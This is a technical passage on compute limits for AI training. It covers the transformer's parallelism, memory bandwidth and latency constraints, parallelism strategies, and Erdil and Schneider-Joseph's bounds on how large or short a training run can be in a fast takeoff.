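Language suited parallel hardware less well than images did. Until about 2017, most leading language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and update a running summary after each one. Each update depends on the previous summary, so a passage of 1,000 tokens takes at least 1,000 serial steps, however many processors are available. Developers could keep a GPU busy by training on many passages at once, but each passage still took as long.

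*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which has no running summary. Each layer lets a token draw directly on what the previous layer computed for other tokens. The whole passage is available during training, so the chip can process all its tokens and predict every next token at once. A mask stops each prediction from using later tokens. The serial chain now runs through the layers, so it doesn't get longer with the text. The paper's larger model trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs and beat every earlier system on a standard test of English-to-German translation.

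Transformers compare pairs of tokens, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length, so a very long text can take more arithmetic than it would in a recurrent network. The extra arithmetic was worthwhile on parallel hardware, which could do many operations at once but couldn't shorten a serial chain. Transformers also link distant words directly, which makes the relationships between them easier to learn. Recurrent networks can also be fast. Mamba, a recurrent design from 2023, uses updates simple enough for a chip to combine many of them in parallel.

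Transformers removed the need to process text one token at a time during training. They still generate text one token at a time, so producing answers and step-by-step reasoning remains serial.

### Speed recovered by rewriting software

Programmers can also make a job faster on the hardware they already have. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020), Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues measured how much speed ordinary programming leaves unused. They wrote a program to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on one 18-core computer, then rewrote it in stages.

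| Version of the program | Running time | Gain over the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Python, a language designed for ease of use | 7 hours | – |
| Java | 40 minutes | 10.8× |
| C, a language closer to the hardware | 9 minutes | 4.4× |
| Work spread over all the cores | 70 seconds | 7.8× |
| Work divided into blocks that fit in fast memory | 3.8 seconds | 18.4× |
| Instructions that handle several numbers at once | 1.1 seconds | 3.5× |
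| The same kind of instructions, chosen by hand | 0.41 seconds | 2.7× |

The final version of the program ran more than 60,000 times as fast as the first on identical hardware. Using all 18 cores made it less than eight times as fast, while arranging the work to suit the computer's memory gave more than twice that speedup. The final version reached only about 40% of the machine's peak speed.

Few programs could be sped up this much, because matrix multiplication is almost perfectly parallel and Python is an unusually slow starting point. Matrix multiplication is also the calculation that AI developers have tuned most heavily. Their Python code calls libraries that are closer to the last row of the table than to the first. An automated programmer could probably make neglected software much faster, but it would not speed up the core of a training run by another factor of 60,000.

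### Growth rates since the clocks stalled

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. The growth reflects both larger production and better chips.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of all AI chips sold | 150% | 9 months |
| Speed per AI chip | about 60% | 1.5 years |
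| Speed per AI chip, on 16-bit numbers only | 36% | 2.3 years |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 49% | 1.7 years |
| AI chip performance per watt | 40% | 2 years |
| Speed of one program on a CPU | 9% | 8 years |

The CPU figure comes from the textbook and the others from Epoch AI, and they cover different periods. The rate for speed per chip goes back to 2015, while the rate for performance per dollar starts in 2023. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar hardly improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. It gives a range of 36% to 66% for the underlying trend.

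Speed per chip has grown faster than speed per watt because newer chips also use more power. Speed per watt has grown 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), but recent progress may be slower. Nvidia's B200 is about three times as fast per watt as the A100 was four years earlier, an increase of roughly 32% a year.

Clock speeds contributed very little to this. The GTX 280's cores ran at 1.3 gigahertz in 2008, and typical GPU clock speeds are still less than twice that. Over ten years, growth of 49% a year multiplies the arithmetic that a dollar buys by more than 50, while growth of 9% a year makes a single serial program about 2.4 times as fast.

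## Why does moving data limit chips more than arithmetic does?

The headline speed of an AI chip is a peak rate, which the chip reaches only if numbers arrive as fast as it can multiply them. For decades, engineers have sped up arithmetic far more than the memory and wires that supply it, so many programs leave most of a chip's multipliers idle, waiting for data.

### Where a chip keeps its data

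The fastest memory in a GPU, called SRAM, is on the chip itself, within millimetres of the multipliers. It is made of ordinary transistors and takes up a lot of silicon, so there isn't much of it. The H100, NVIDIA's main AI chip of 2022, has about 120 megabytes, based on figures for a server with eight of them in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024). The parameters of a large language model can fill hundreds of gigabytes.

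Most of the parameters therefore sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of DRAM chips beside the processor. DRAM stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. It fits much more data into the same space than SRAM but takes longer to read. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM.

Data that isn't in a GPU's own memory has to come from other GPUs. NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link, connects GPUs within a server or a rack (a cabinet of servers). A slower network, such as InfiniBand, connects the racks.

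| Where the data comes from | Bandwidth per H100 (2022) | Bandwidth per Rubin GPU (2026) | Latency | Energy per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip memory | about 30 TB/s | – | 1–20 nanoseconds | about 0.1 picojoules |
| Stacked memory | 3.35 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | tens to hundreds of nanoseconds | about 3 picojoules |
| GPUs on the same fast links | 0.9 TB/s | 3 TB/s | about 1 microsecond | about 5 picojoules |
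| GPUs across the network | 0.1 TB/s | 0.45 TB/s | 1 microsecond or more | about 20 picojoules |

A terabyte (TB) is a trillion bytes, and a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule. The Rubin figures come from NVIDIA, and link bandwidths count traffic in both directions. The energy figure for stacked memory follows from *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026), which gives 40 watts for a stack that delivers 1.6 terabytes a second. The other energy figures are typical engineering values and could be off by a factor of two or three.

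Data stored farther from a chip's multipliers arrives later and at lower bandwidth, and usually takes more energy to fetch. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts the energy of fetching 64 bits from ordinary DRAM at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, roughly a thousand times that of an arithmetic operation. Those figures are for 45-nanometre chips. Stacked memory has since greatly reduced the energy needed to fetch data, but arithmetic now takes less energy too. An H100 running at its full 700 watts can do about 10¹⁵ multiply-add pairs a second on 8-bit numbers, or 0.7 picojoules per pair. Reading one 8-bit number from stacked memory takes about 24 picojoules, roughly 35 times as much.

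### Arithmetic intensity

Slow memory matters less when a program reuses each number it fetches more often. Arithmetic intensity measures this reuse as the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Here, an operation is a multiply-accumulate (MAC), which is one multiplication and one addition.

The H100 can perform 10¹⁵ MAC per second on 8-bit numbers, and its memory delivers 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second. Dividing the first by the second, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph get about 299 MAC per byte. A program with a lower intensity has to wait for memory. Engineers express this with a rule called the roofline model:

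speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Multiplying large matrices has a high intensity. Multiplying two N × N matrices takes N³ MACs. With 8-bit numbers and ideal use of on-chip memory, the chip reads N² bytes for each input and writes N² bytes for the result. The intensity is therefore N³/3N², or N/3 MACs per byte, so N must be about 900 to reach the 299 needed for peak speed. When N is 90, the intensity is 30 and the chip can reach only a tenth of its peak speed.

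A language model writing a single answer for a single user is close to the worst case, because the chip uses each parameter it reads for only one multiplication per token. With 8-bit parameters, that is one MAC per byte, so the H100 runs at 1/299 of its peak, or about 0.3%. Doubling the memory bandwidth would double the speed, but even ten times as many multipliers would make no difference.

*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compared two models of about the same size on an Intel server processor. GPT-2 generates one token at a time, while BERT-Base processes a whole passage at once. The two did similar amounts of arithmetic, but GPT-2 took much longer because it had to move far more data.

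Companies that run language models can recover much of the lost speed by answering many users at once, so that the chip uses each parameter many times per read. This raises throughput but doesn't make any single answer come faster. Splitting a job across more chips tends to reduce the amount of arithmetic each chip does per byte of data moved, because each chip gets a smaller piece of the matrix. That is one reason training runs can't grow indefinitely without wasting much of their hardware.

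### How the gap grew

The problem is older than modern AI. The computer scientist John Ousterhout warned in 1990 that memory bandwidth wasn't keeping up with processor speed. In 1995 William Wulf and Sally McKee called the growing gap the "memory wall".

Designers had tried to compensate for slow memory with caches, small, fast memories that keep copies of recently used data. Wulf and McKee argued that caches would not be enough. Suppose a processor performs one operation per clock tick and finds 80% of its data in the cache. One operation in five then waits for DRAM. If each fetch takes more than five ticks, memory limits the speed of the whole program, and faster arithmetic doesn't help. Designers responded by adding more levels of cache. *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022) traces this trend from Intel's 386 to IBM's Power 8 in 2014. The extra levels help programs that reuse the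 same data, but not a program that reads hundreds of gigabytes of parameters once per token.

Gholami and colleagues estimated how far the trends had diverged over 20 years. The last two rows of the table apply the same comparison to the H100 and Rubin, using 8-bit arithmetic.

| Growth | Arithmetic | Memory bandwidth | Link bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per two years, long-run trend | 3.0× | 1.6× | 1.4× |
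| Over 20 years | 60,000× | 100× | 30× |
| Per two years, H100 to Rubin | 3.0× | 2.4× | 1.8× for NVLink, 2.1× for the network |
| Over four years, H100 to Rubin | 8.8× | 5.7× | 3.3× for NVLink, 4.5× for the network |

The 20-year totals exaggerate the problem somewhat, because part of the growth in arithmetic speed came from using shorter numbers, which also take less bandwidth to move. Ma and Patterson avoid this by looking only at 64-bit arithmetic, which became 80 times as fast on NVIDIA's GPUs between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth grew 17-fold. The gap therefore widened by a factor of nearly five in ten years, whereas it would have widened by a factor of 23 at the long-run rates from Gholami and colleagues.

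Ma and Patterson expect the gap to keep growing, though it has recently grown slowly, at least at NVIDIA. Rubin needs about 456 multiply-accumulates per byte, against 299 for the H100, which means matrices nearly 1,400 wide instead of 900. Network bandwidth has kept pace with arithmetic in at least one period. Between the V100 and the H100, the 16-bit arithmetic speed and network bandwidth of NVIDIA's eight-GPU servers both grew eightfold, while memory bandwidth grew less than fourfold, according to the specifications that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph list.

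Rubin would have had a better balance between memory bandwidth and arithmetic if its memory had met NVIDIA's original target. The company first announced 22 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth and 3.6 of NVLink bandwidth. It later cut these to 19.2 and 3 but did not change the arithmetic figures, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, a Hungarian report from November 2026. SemiAnalysis had expected something like this, because NVIDIA had asked memory makers to run each connection well above the industry-standard speed and they were struggling to do it.

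### Why wires fell behind transistors

A transistor gets faster as it shrinks, but a wire doesn't. The time a signal takes to travel along a thin wire on a chip depends on the wire's resistance multiplied by its capacitance. If engineers shrink a wire by a factor of 1.4 in every dimension, its cross-section halves and its length falls by a factor of 1.4, so its resistance rises by a factor of 1.4. Its capacitance falls by the same factor, so the signal takes as long as before, while the transistors at either end have become 1.4 times as fast. Dennard and his colleagues pointed this out in their 1974 paper on scaling.

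Wires that run across the whole chip do worse, because chips haven't become smaller. If such a wire keeps its length while its cross-section halves each generation, its resistance doubles and its capacitance hardly changes, so its delay doubles too. After five generations, the wire would be 32 times slower and the transistors about five times faster. Designers avoid this by making long wires thicker and adding amplifiers, which take up space and power. In the late 1990s manufacturers also began replacing aluminium wires with copper, which conducts better, but this was a one-time gain. The narrowest copper wires now conduct worse than thick ones because electrons scatter off their surfaces.

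The energy needed to move data a given distance has also been hard to reduce. A millimetre of wire has a capacitance of about 0.2 picofarads, which has changed little over the decades. At 0.75 volts, charging and discharging one centimetre of wire produces about 1 picojoule of heat. Moving a 32-bit number across a chip can therefore take more energy than multiplying it.

The length of the chip's edge also limits how much data can move on and off it. Multipliers fill the chip's area, but the connections to stacked memory run along the edge, which Ma and Patterson call the "shoreline". Doubling the number of multipliers in the same area doesn't lengthen the edge. The connections also have to be big enough for a factory to join two chips reliably, so they can't shrink as fast as transistors. The first stacked memory, in 2013, had 1,024 data connections per stack, and the number didn't double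 until 2026. In between, most of the added bandwidth came from sending bits faster over each connection and putting more stacks around each processor.

### The floor under latency

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. Signals in cables and optical fibres move at about two-thirds of that speed, so they cover 10 centimetres in one tick of a 2-gigahertz chip's clock. A signal takes 20 ticks to travel through two metres of cable within a rack, and 2,000 ticks to travel 200 metres across a data centre. Between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, a message takes 5 milliseconds each way, or 10 million ticks.

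Within a building, most of the delay comes from the equipment, not the distance. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the latency of a single InfiniBand message at about 1 microsecond, but the signal travels 20 metres in a tenth of that time. The sender has to turn the data into a stream of bits, each switch on the route has to read the address and choose an exit, and the receiver has to check for errors. The GPU adds its own delay. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that even a tiny matrix multiplication took about 4.5 microseconds, or thousands of clock cycles, on an A100 running NVIDIA's standard software.

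Better engineering could reduce these delays, but probably not by much more than a factor of ten. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for one matrix multiplication and the accompanying data exchange. Cutting that to 0.9 microseconds would leave it at only several times the latency of a DRAM read, and they doubt that any technology similar to today's could go lower.

Latency matters most when chips exchange many small messages. GPUs that share a layer of a neural network each compute part of a sum, and then every GPU needs the total. This exchange is called an all-reduce. Reddi (2026), in *MLSYS·IM*, estimates how long it takes when N chips send M bytes over links with bandwidth B and latency α:

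time = 2 × (N − 1)/N × M/B + 2 × (N − 1) × α

The first term is the time needed to move the data, and the second is the waiting time for 2 × (N − 1) messages sent one after another. For example, eight GPUs might have links that carry 450 gigabytes per second each way with a latency of 1 microsecond. If M is a gigabyte, moving the data takes 3.9 milliseconds and waiting adds only 14 microseconds. If M is 10 kilobytes, moving the data takes 0.04 microseconds, but waiting still adds 14 microseconds. Doubling the bandwidth would nearly halve the total time for the large exchange but barely change it for the small one.

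The formula assumes the chips pass data round in a ring. Other arrangements need fewer steps, and some switches can add up the numbers passing through them. But while developers in a hurry can raise bandwidth by running more links side by side, they can't reduce latency just by buying more equipment. Ma and Patterson think latency now matters more than bandwidth for the links that language models use when generating text, because the messages are small and frequent.

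### New hardware in 2025 and 2026

Chipmakers have made more progress on bandwidth than on latency. HBM4, the stacked memory that arrived in 2026, delivers about 2 terabytes a second per stack in its standard form, up from 1.25 for the previous generation. A single read still takes about as long as before, but a job that reads billions of parameters finishes sooner. The extra bandwidth is expensive. Ma and Patterson report that the price of stacked memory per unit of bandwidth rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, while that of ordinary DRAM more than halved between 2022 and 2025. Memory makers also can't produce enough stacked memory to meet demand.

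One alternative is to stack memory directly on top of the processor. Connections can then cover the whole face of the chip instead of just its edge, which increases bandwidth and shortens the wires. However, the stack is harder to cool because it has less surface through which to lose heat. Ma and Patterson suggest running the processor at a low clock speed and voltage, which would slow a job only slightly if it spends most of its time waiting for memory. They also recommend stacks of flash memory, the type used in phones and memory cards. These would hold about ten times as much data as HBM at a similar bandwidth, but latency would be worse because each read would take microseconds.

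Rack-scale links let more GPUs communicate at high bandwidth. In the H100's standard servers, NVLink connected eight GPUs, and traffic to any other GPU used a network with about a ninth of the bandwidth. NVIDIA's current racks connect 72 GPUs. Lockwood notes that one such rack contains 5,000 copper cables totalling two miles. Copper works well only over a few metres at these speeds, so the fast links mostly stop at the edge of the rack. The main gain is bandwidth. Each message still takes about as long, but latency improves indirectly because a model that fits in one rack needs fewer trips through the wider network.

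Optical fibre carries data much further than copper wire. Until recently, the parts that convert electrical signals to light sat in separate modules at the edge of a switch, and the electrical signal lost strength on its way there. Manufacturers now put these parts in the same package as the switch chip. One example is NVIDIA's Spectrum-6 switch, which has a total bandwidth of 102.4 terabits a second according to Hashrate Index. When NVIDIA announced its first switches of this kind in 2025, it said they would be 3.5 times as power-efficient as switches with separate modules. A data centre can use the power it saves to run more bandwidth. Latency falls only slightly, because the light still travels the same distance and each switch still processes the message.

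Wafer-scale chips improve bandwidth and latency. Manufacturers normally cut a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across, into dozens of chips. The American company Cerebras makes one processor from almost the whole wafer, so data that would otherwise travel between chips stays on the silicon. Its WSE-3 processor has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory with a bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes a second, about 1,100 times that of Rubin's stacked memory.

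The Groq 3, which NVIDIA sells alongside Rubin, also relies on on-chip memory but is an ordinary-sized chip. That memory holds only about 500 megabytes, but Hashrate Index puts its bandwidth at about 80 terabytes a second, roughly four times that of Rubin's stacked memory.

Both designs are limited by their memory capacity. Holding a model with a trillion 8-bit parameters in on-chip memory would take at least 23 Cerebras wafers or 2,000 Groq chips, and the data would then have to cross the links between them. Ma and Patterson point out that both companies first used only on-chip memory but later had to add external DRAM as language models became too large to fit on the chips.

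## How large, and how short, can a training run be?

A large training run spreads one job over tens of thousands of chips, so it depends on the links between the chips as well as on each chip's memory. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that a three-month run on H100s could reach about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP before those links left much of the hardware idle, and could not exceed about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP no matter how many chips the developer bought. Their formulas also give the shortest time in which a run of a given size could finish, which matters for a fast takeoff.

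### Four ways to split the work

Each update of a model's parameters begins with a batch of text. In the forward pass, the model processes the batch one layer after another and produces predictions. In the backward pass, the program starts from the errors in those predictions and works back through the layers to compute the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to make to each parameter. It then adjusts all the parameters together and starts on the next batch.

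Developers divide this work in four ways, and usually combine them. In data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and process different parts of the batch. At the end of the update, the groups add their gradients together, so each copy receives about two numbers per parameter.

Tensor parallelism splits matrices across chips, so the chips have to combine their partial sums several times in each layer. This takes so much communication that developers usually use tensor parallelism only among chips that share the fastest links.

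Pipeline parallelism divides the layers into stages and puts each stage on different chips. Little data moves between stages, only the intermediate results for each token, but the later stages sit idle until the first results reach them. If a developer sends a whole batch through eight stages in one piece, each stage is idle 88% of the time. Cutting the batch into 32 pieces lets the stages work at the same time and reduces the idle time to 18%. Newer schedules can remove nearly all of it by filling the gaps with gradient calculations that no other stage depends on. However, smaller pieces lower the arithmetic intensity.

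Expert parallelism applies only to sparse models, also called mixtures of experts. Each layer of such a model contains several sets of parameters, called experts, and each token uses only one or a few of them. The developer puts different experts on different chips, and each token goes to the chips that hold its experts.

| Method | What the chips divide | What they exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The batch | Gradients for every parameter, once per update |
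| Tensor parallelism | The matrices in each layer | Partial sums for every token, several times per layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | The sequence of layers | Results for each token, once per stage in each direction |
| Expert parallelism | The experts in each layer | Results for each token, whenever its next expert is on another chip |

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that the list is complete because a single matrix multiplication can be split only along the batch or along the sides of the parameter matrix, and the other two methods assign different multiplications to different chips. No method works well alone on a very large cluster. If network traffic were the only concern, the best way to use 16 times as many chips would be to double both data parallelism and pipeline parallelism and quadruple tensor parallelism.

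### Layers and updates must wait their turn

A pipeline can keep every stage busy with different tokens, but each token still has to pass through the layers in order, and the weight updates still have to run one after another.

A developer can shorten the chain of updates by putting more text in each batch. A small batch gives a rough estimate of the best direction to move the parameters, much as a small poll gives a rough estimate of how people will vote. Averaging over more text improves the estimate, so each update can take a larger step. The critical batch size is roughly the size beyond which adding more text hardly improves the estimate.

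Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, give the trade-off as a formula. If B is the batch size and B_crit the critical batch size, then reaching a given quality takes:

text needed = minimum text × (1 + B/B_crit)

updates needed = minimum updates × (1 + B_crit/B)

| Batch size | Text needed, relative to the minimum | Updates needed, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of critical | 1.1× | 11× |
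| Critical | 2× | 2× |
| Ten times critical | 11× | 1.1× |

Raising the batch size from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size cuts the number of updates by a factor of 5.5 and requires less than twice as much text. The next tenfold increase requires 5.5 times as much text and cuts the number of updates by less than half.

Researchers disagree about how quickly the critical batch size grows as models improve. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows as the sixth root of training compute, because the closer a model gets to perfect prediction, the more text it takes to detect the remaining errors. DeepSeek reported growth at about the cube root of compute. Bergsma and colleagues at Cerebras found that the critical batch size depends on the amount of training text and grows roughly as its square root. For models trained with the usual ratio of text to parameters, this means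 growth at about the fourth root of compute, between the other two estimates. Their largest model had only 3.3 billion parameters, so applying this result to frontier models is a long extrapolation.

The critical batch size also changes during a run. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) reports that in OLMo, a family of open models, it starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off. Starting with small batches and enlarging them during training let a model with a billion parameters slightly outperform the original with 43% fewer updates.

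### The latency bound

Latency is too small to matter in ordinary training runs. When Falcon-180B, a large model from 2023, was trained, a typical matrix multiplication would have taken about a millisecond on each A100 GPU, while the minimum set by latency is a few microseconds. But larger models need more training text. If batches don't grow in proportion, the run needs more updates, and each has to finish sooner for the run to take the same time.

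Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat a model as a stack of L layers, each with two matrix multiplications. Each multiplication, together with its data exchange, takes at least t_L. An update has to go forward through the layers and back again, so it takes at least 4 × L × t_L, even with unlimited chips. With 100 layers and a t_L of 9 microseconds, the minimum is 3.6 milliseconds.

Three months is about 7.9 million seconds, enough for 2.2 billion such updates. With 4 million tokens in each batch, the model could train on 8.7 × 10¹⁵ tokens. The Chinchilla rule (Hoffmann et al., 2022) is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives a model with about 4.4 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Training uses about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the paper's absolute limit is roughly 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

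A run that fast would leave most of its chips idle most of the time. Keeping them busy requires an efficient pipeline, which sends about 2L pieces of each batch through the model. Each chip then has to do six multiplications per piece, two forward and four backward, so an update takes at least 12 × L × t_L. That is three times as long. The run has time for a third as many updates, and therefore a third as many tokens and a third as many parameters, which reduces the total compute ninefold:

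T ≤ (1 / 960E) × ((b / L) × (t_train / t_L))²

| Symbol | Meaning | Value used |
|---|---|---|
| T | Total compute of the run, in MAC | – |
| E | Experts in each layer, of which a token uses one | 1 (a model without separate experts) |
| b | Batch size in tokens | 4 million |
| L | Number of layers | 100 |
| t_train | Length of the run | 3 months |
| t_L | Shortest time for one multiplication and its exchange | 9 microseconds |

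With these values, b/L is 40,000 and t_train/t_L is about 8.7 × 10¹¹. Their product is 3.5 × 10¹⁶. Squaring that and dividing by 960 gives 1.3 × 10³⁰ MAC, or about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

The square makes the result sensitive to its inputs, and according to the paper, the result could be off by one or two orders of magnitude. The model is also optimistic in some ways. For example, it leaves out chip failures, which are a constant problem on large clusters.

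### Bandwidth runs out first

Long before latency becomes a problem, ordinary links can't carry data fast enough to keep the chips busy. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month runs to find the size at which utilisation, the share of peak arithmetic that a job uses, fell below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. For models without separate experts, this happened at 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP on V100s, 3 × 10²⁸ on A100s and 2 × 10²⁸ on H100s. The H100 did slightly worse than the A100 because its arithmetic had improved more than its links.

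They then repeated the H100 simulation with imaginary improvements:

| Hardware | Largest three-month run at good utilisation |
|---|---|
| Standard H100 servers | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All latencies ten times lower | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| NVLink speeds between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| Unlimited network bandwidth and ten times lower latency | 9 × 10³¹ FLOP |

Either improvement alone raises the limit 5- to 20-fold, and both together raise it 2,500-fold. NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks are a step toward these improvements. Money could run out before training runs reach these limits. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars.

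A developer with enough chips can also go past the bandwidth limit by accepting lower utilisation. When bandwidth is the bottleneck, utilisation falls in inverse proportion to only the third or fourth root of the number of GPUs. If it is the fourth root, 16 times as many GPUs run at half the utilisation and do eight times as much work per second. Once latency is the bottleneck, adding GPUs no longer increases the work done per second.

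### Training in a week or a day

In both the latency and bandwidth formulas, compute is proportional to the square of the time allowed. Halving the time halves the number of updates, and so the amount of text. A model trained on half the text should have half the parameters, so compute falls to a quarter. The figures below are calculated from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas, with batch size and number of layers held constant.

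| Length of run | Good utilisation on ordinary H100 links | Good utilisation, limited only by latency | Absolute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 2 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| 1 month | 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| 1 week | 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| 1 day | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Many leading models have used less. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) puts most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOP. These figures include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread. Vladimir Nesov, commenting there, guesses that Anthropic's next large model will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

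Three-month runs are therefore still some way below the limits. In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected runs to reach 10²⁸ FLOP in about three years, assuming that compute kept growing 4.2-fold a year. If the leading models of 2026 used no more compute than Grok 4 did in 2025, runs will probably reach that size later than they expected.

Very short runs are already close to the limits. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP could finish in about six days at good utilisation on ordinary links, using roughly 180,000 H100s at their peak 16-bit speed. Finishing in one day would take 1.2 million H100s if the work divided perfectly, and two to three million allowing for falling utilisation. Newer chips would reduce that number, and latency wouldn't rule the run out, since the latency bound allows 10²⁶ FLOP in about 14 hours even at good utilisation.

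For a model a hundred times larger, trained with 10²⁸ FLOP, the shortest possible training run takes nearly two days, and a run with good utilisation on ordinary links takes about two months. If each generation of AI needs a much larger training run than the last, a takeoff of a few days doesn't leave enough time for even one such run. If better algorithms let each generation train on a similar amount of compute, these limits would allow a new model every week or so.

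### Ways round the limits

Some of the assumptions behind these numbers could change. The bounds scale with (b/L)², so doubling the batch size without adding layers would quadruple them. When Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's full simulation uses DeepSeek's faster growth in batch size, the limit for efficient three-month runs rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, though they call this "rather optimistic".

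The slower growth Bergsma and colleagues measured would raise the three-month latency bound about fiftyfold, to roughly 10³² FLOP. (This too is a calculation from the paper's formulas.) The one-day bound would rise only about sixfold, to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, because the critical batch size grows with the amount of text and a short run processes less text. Larger batches therefore do more to make runs bigger than to make them shorter. Second-order methods, which estimate how the gradient itself changes as the parameters move, might allow much larger batches, but it is unclear whether they will ever be practical at this scale.

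Wider, shallower models would help too, since halving the number of layers would also quadruple the bounds. Developers have tended to increase the number of layers roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little good research on how much quality a model loses if developers don't add those layers.

Making a model sparse can raise or lower the bound. Adding experts lowers it in proportion to their number, but may also allow larger batches, which raise it. The bound rises overall only if the batch size grows faster than the square root of the number of experts.

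A developer in a hurry could also ignore the 20-token rule. If latency is what limits a run, making each layer wider adds arithmetic without adding steps, so a very large model trained on relatively little text could reach a given quality sooner, though it would waste compute. Bergsma and colleagues found this in the extreme case where chips do all the arithmetic for a token at once. When training time depends on the total amount of arithmetic instead, they found that small models trained on extra text are the better choice. Strictly speaking, the "absolute" limit therefore applies only to runs that balance model size and text in the usual way.

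Training across several sites gives a developer more chips but increases latency. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across multiple clusters, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. Suppose two sites 1,000 kilometres apart share a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with batches of 4 million tokens. If the run lasts three months, each update takes about 1.7 seconds, so a 10-millisecond round trip between the sites hardly matters. Each site has to receive about 1.8 terabytes of gradients per update, or around a terabyte a second. To finish the same run in a day, each update could take only 19 milliseconds. The round trip would take about half of that, and the link would have to carry nearly 100 terabytes a second. Distant sites are therefore useful for long, large runs, but they help little with very short ones unless they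 exchange gradients less often.

The simplest way around this limit is to keep improving the same model through post-training, the stages that follow the initial training on text, instead of starting again, as Chan and colleagues suggest. Nesov thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic also resume the initial training of existing models. Either way, the new model builds on millions of updates made months earlier, so only the additional updates have to fit within a short takeoff.

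### Reinforcement learning has to wait for answers

Reinforcement learning during post-training adds another serial delay, because the model has to generate an answer one token at a time before the training program can score it and update the model's weights. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's bounds don't include this delay.

If each answer is 100,000 tokens long and the model writes 100 tokens a second, an answer takes about 17 minutes. A training run that waits for a full set of answers before each update could then make about 7,900 updates in three months, or 86 a day, although the latency bound at good utilisation allows an update every 11 milliseconds. Some tasks take longer because the model has to run software and wait for the results. If an attempt takes an hour, only 24 updates fit in a day.

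Extra chips let the model make more attempts at once, which improves each update up to a point, but they don't make a long attempt finish much sooner. Developers can keep chips busy by updating the model with whichever attempts are finished while other chips continue generating attempts with a slightly older version. This raises throughput, but the model still can't learn from an attempt until that attempt ends.

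How much this slows a takeoff depends on how many updates a useful improvement needs. At 17 minutes each, 300 updates take about three and a half days and 3,000 take five weeks. Updates would be quicker with shorter tasks, but a system learning to do long research projects can't practise only on short ones. So the main way to avoid a new training run could itself take days or weeks.

### Why runs may stop getting longer

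Epoch AI found in 2025 that the training time of leading language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. It expected runs to stop getting longer around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029, when they would last about nine months.

The limit on a training run's length is economic. If a developer wants a model by a certain date, starting a month earlier adds a month of computing but commits the run to older algorithms and chips. If progress multiplies the value of each day's computing by G every year, the best length for a run is 1/ln(G) years. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware performance per dollar 1.35-fold, so G is about 4 and the best length is 8.6 months, the same as Epoch AI's central estimate. *The longest training run*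 (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the argument, put the limit at 14 to 15 months.

The trend implies runs of about seven and a half months by December 2026, but the available evidence suggests that many are shorter. Chan and colleagues say that runs can take three months or more, and a cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would finish 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. However, companies seldom publish how long they train, and Epoch AI's trend rests on 38 models. It is also harder to say when a run begins or ends if companies resume training old models. The forecast may still prove right for the very largest models, but most of the Claude models of 2026 would not have needed nine months.

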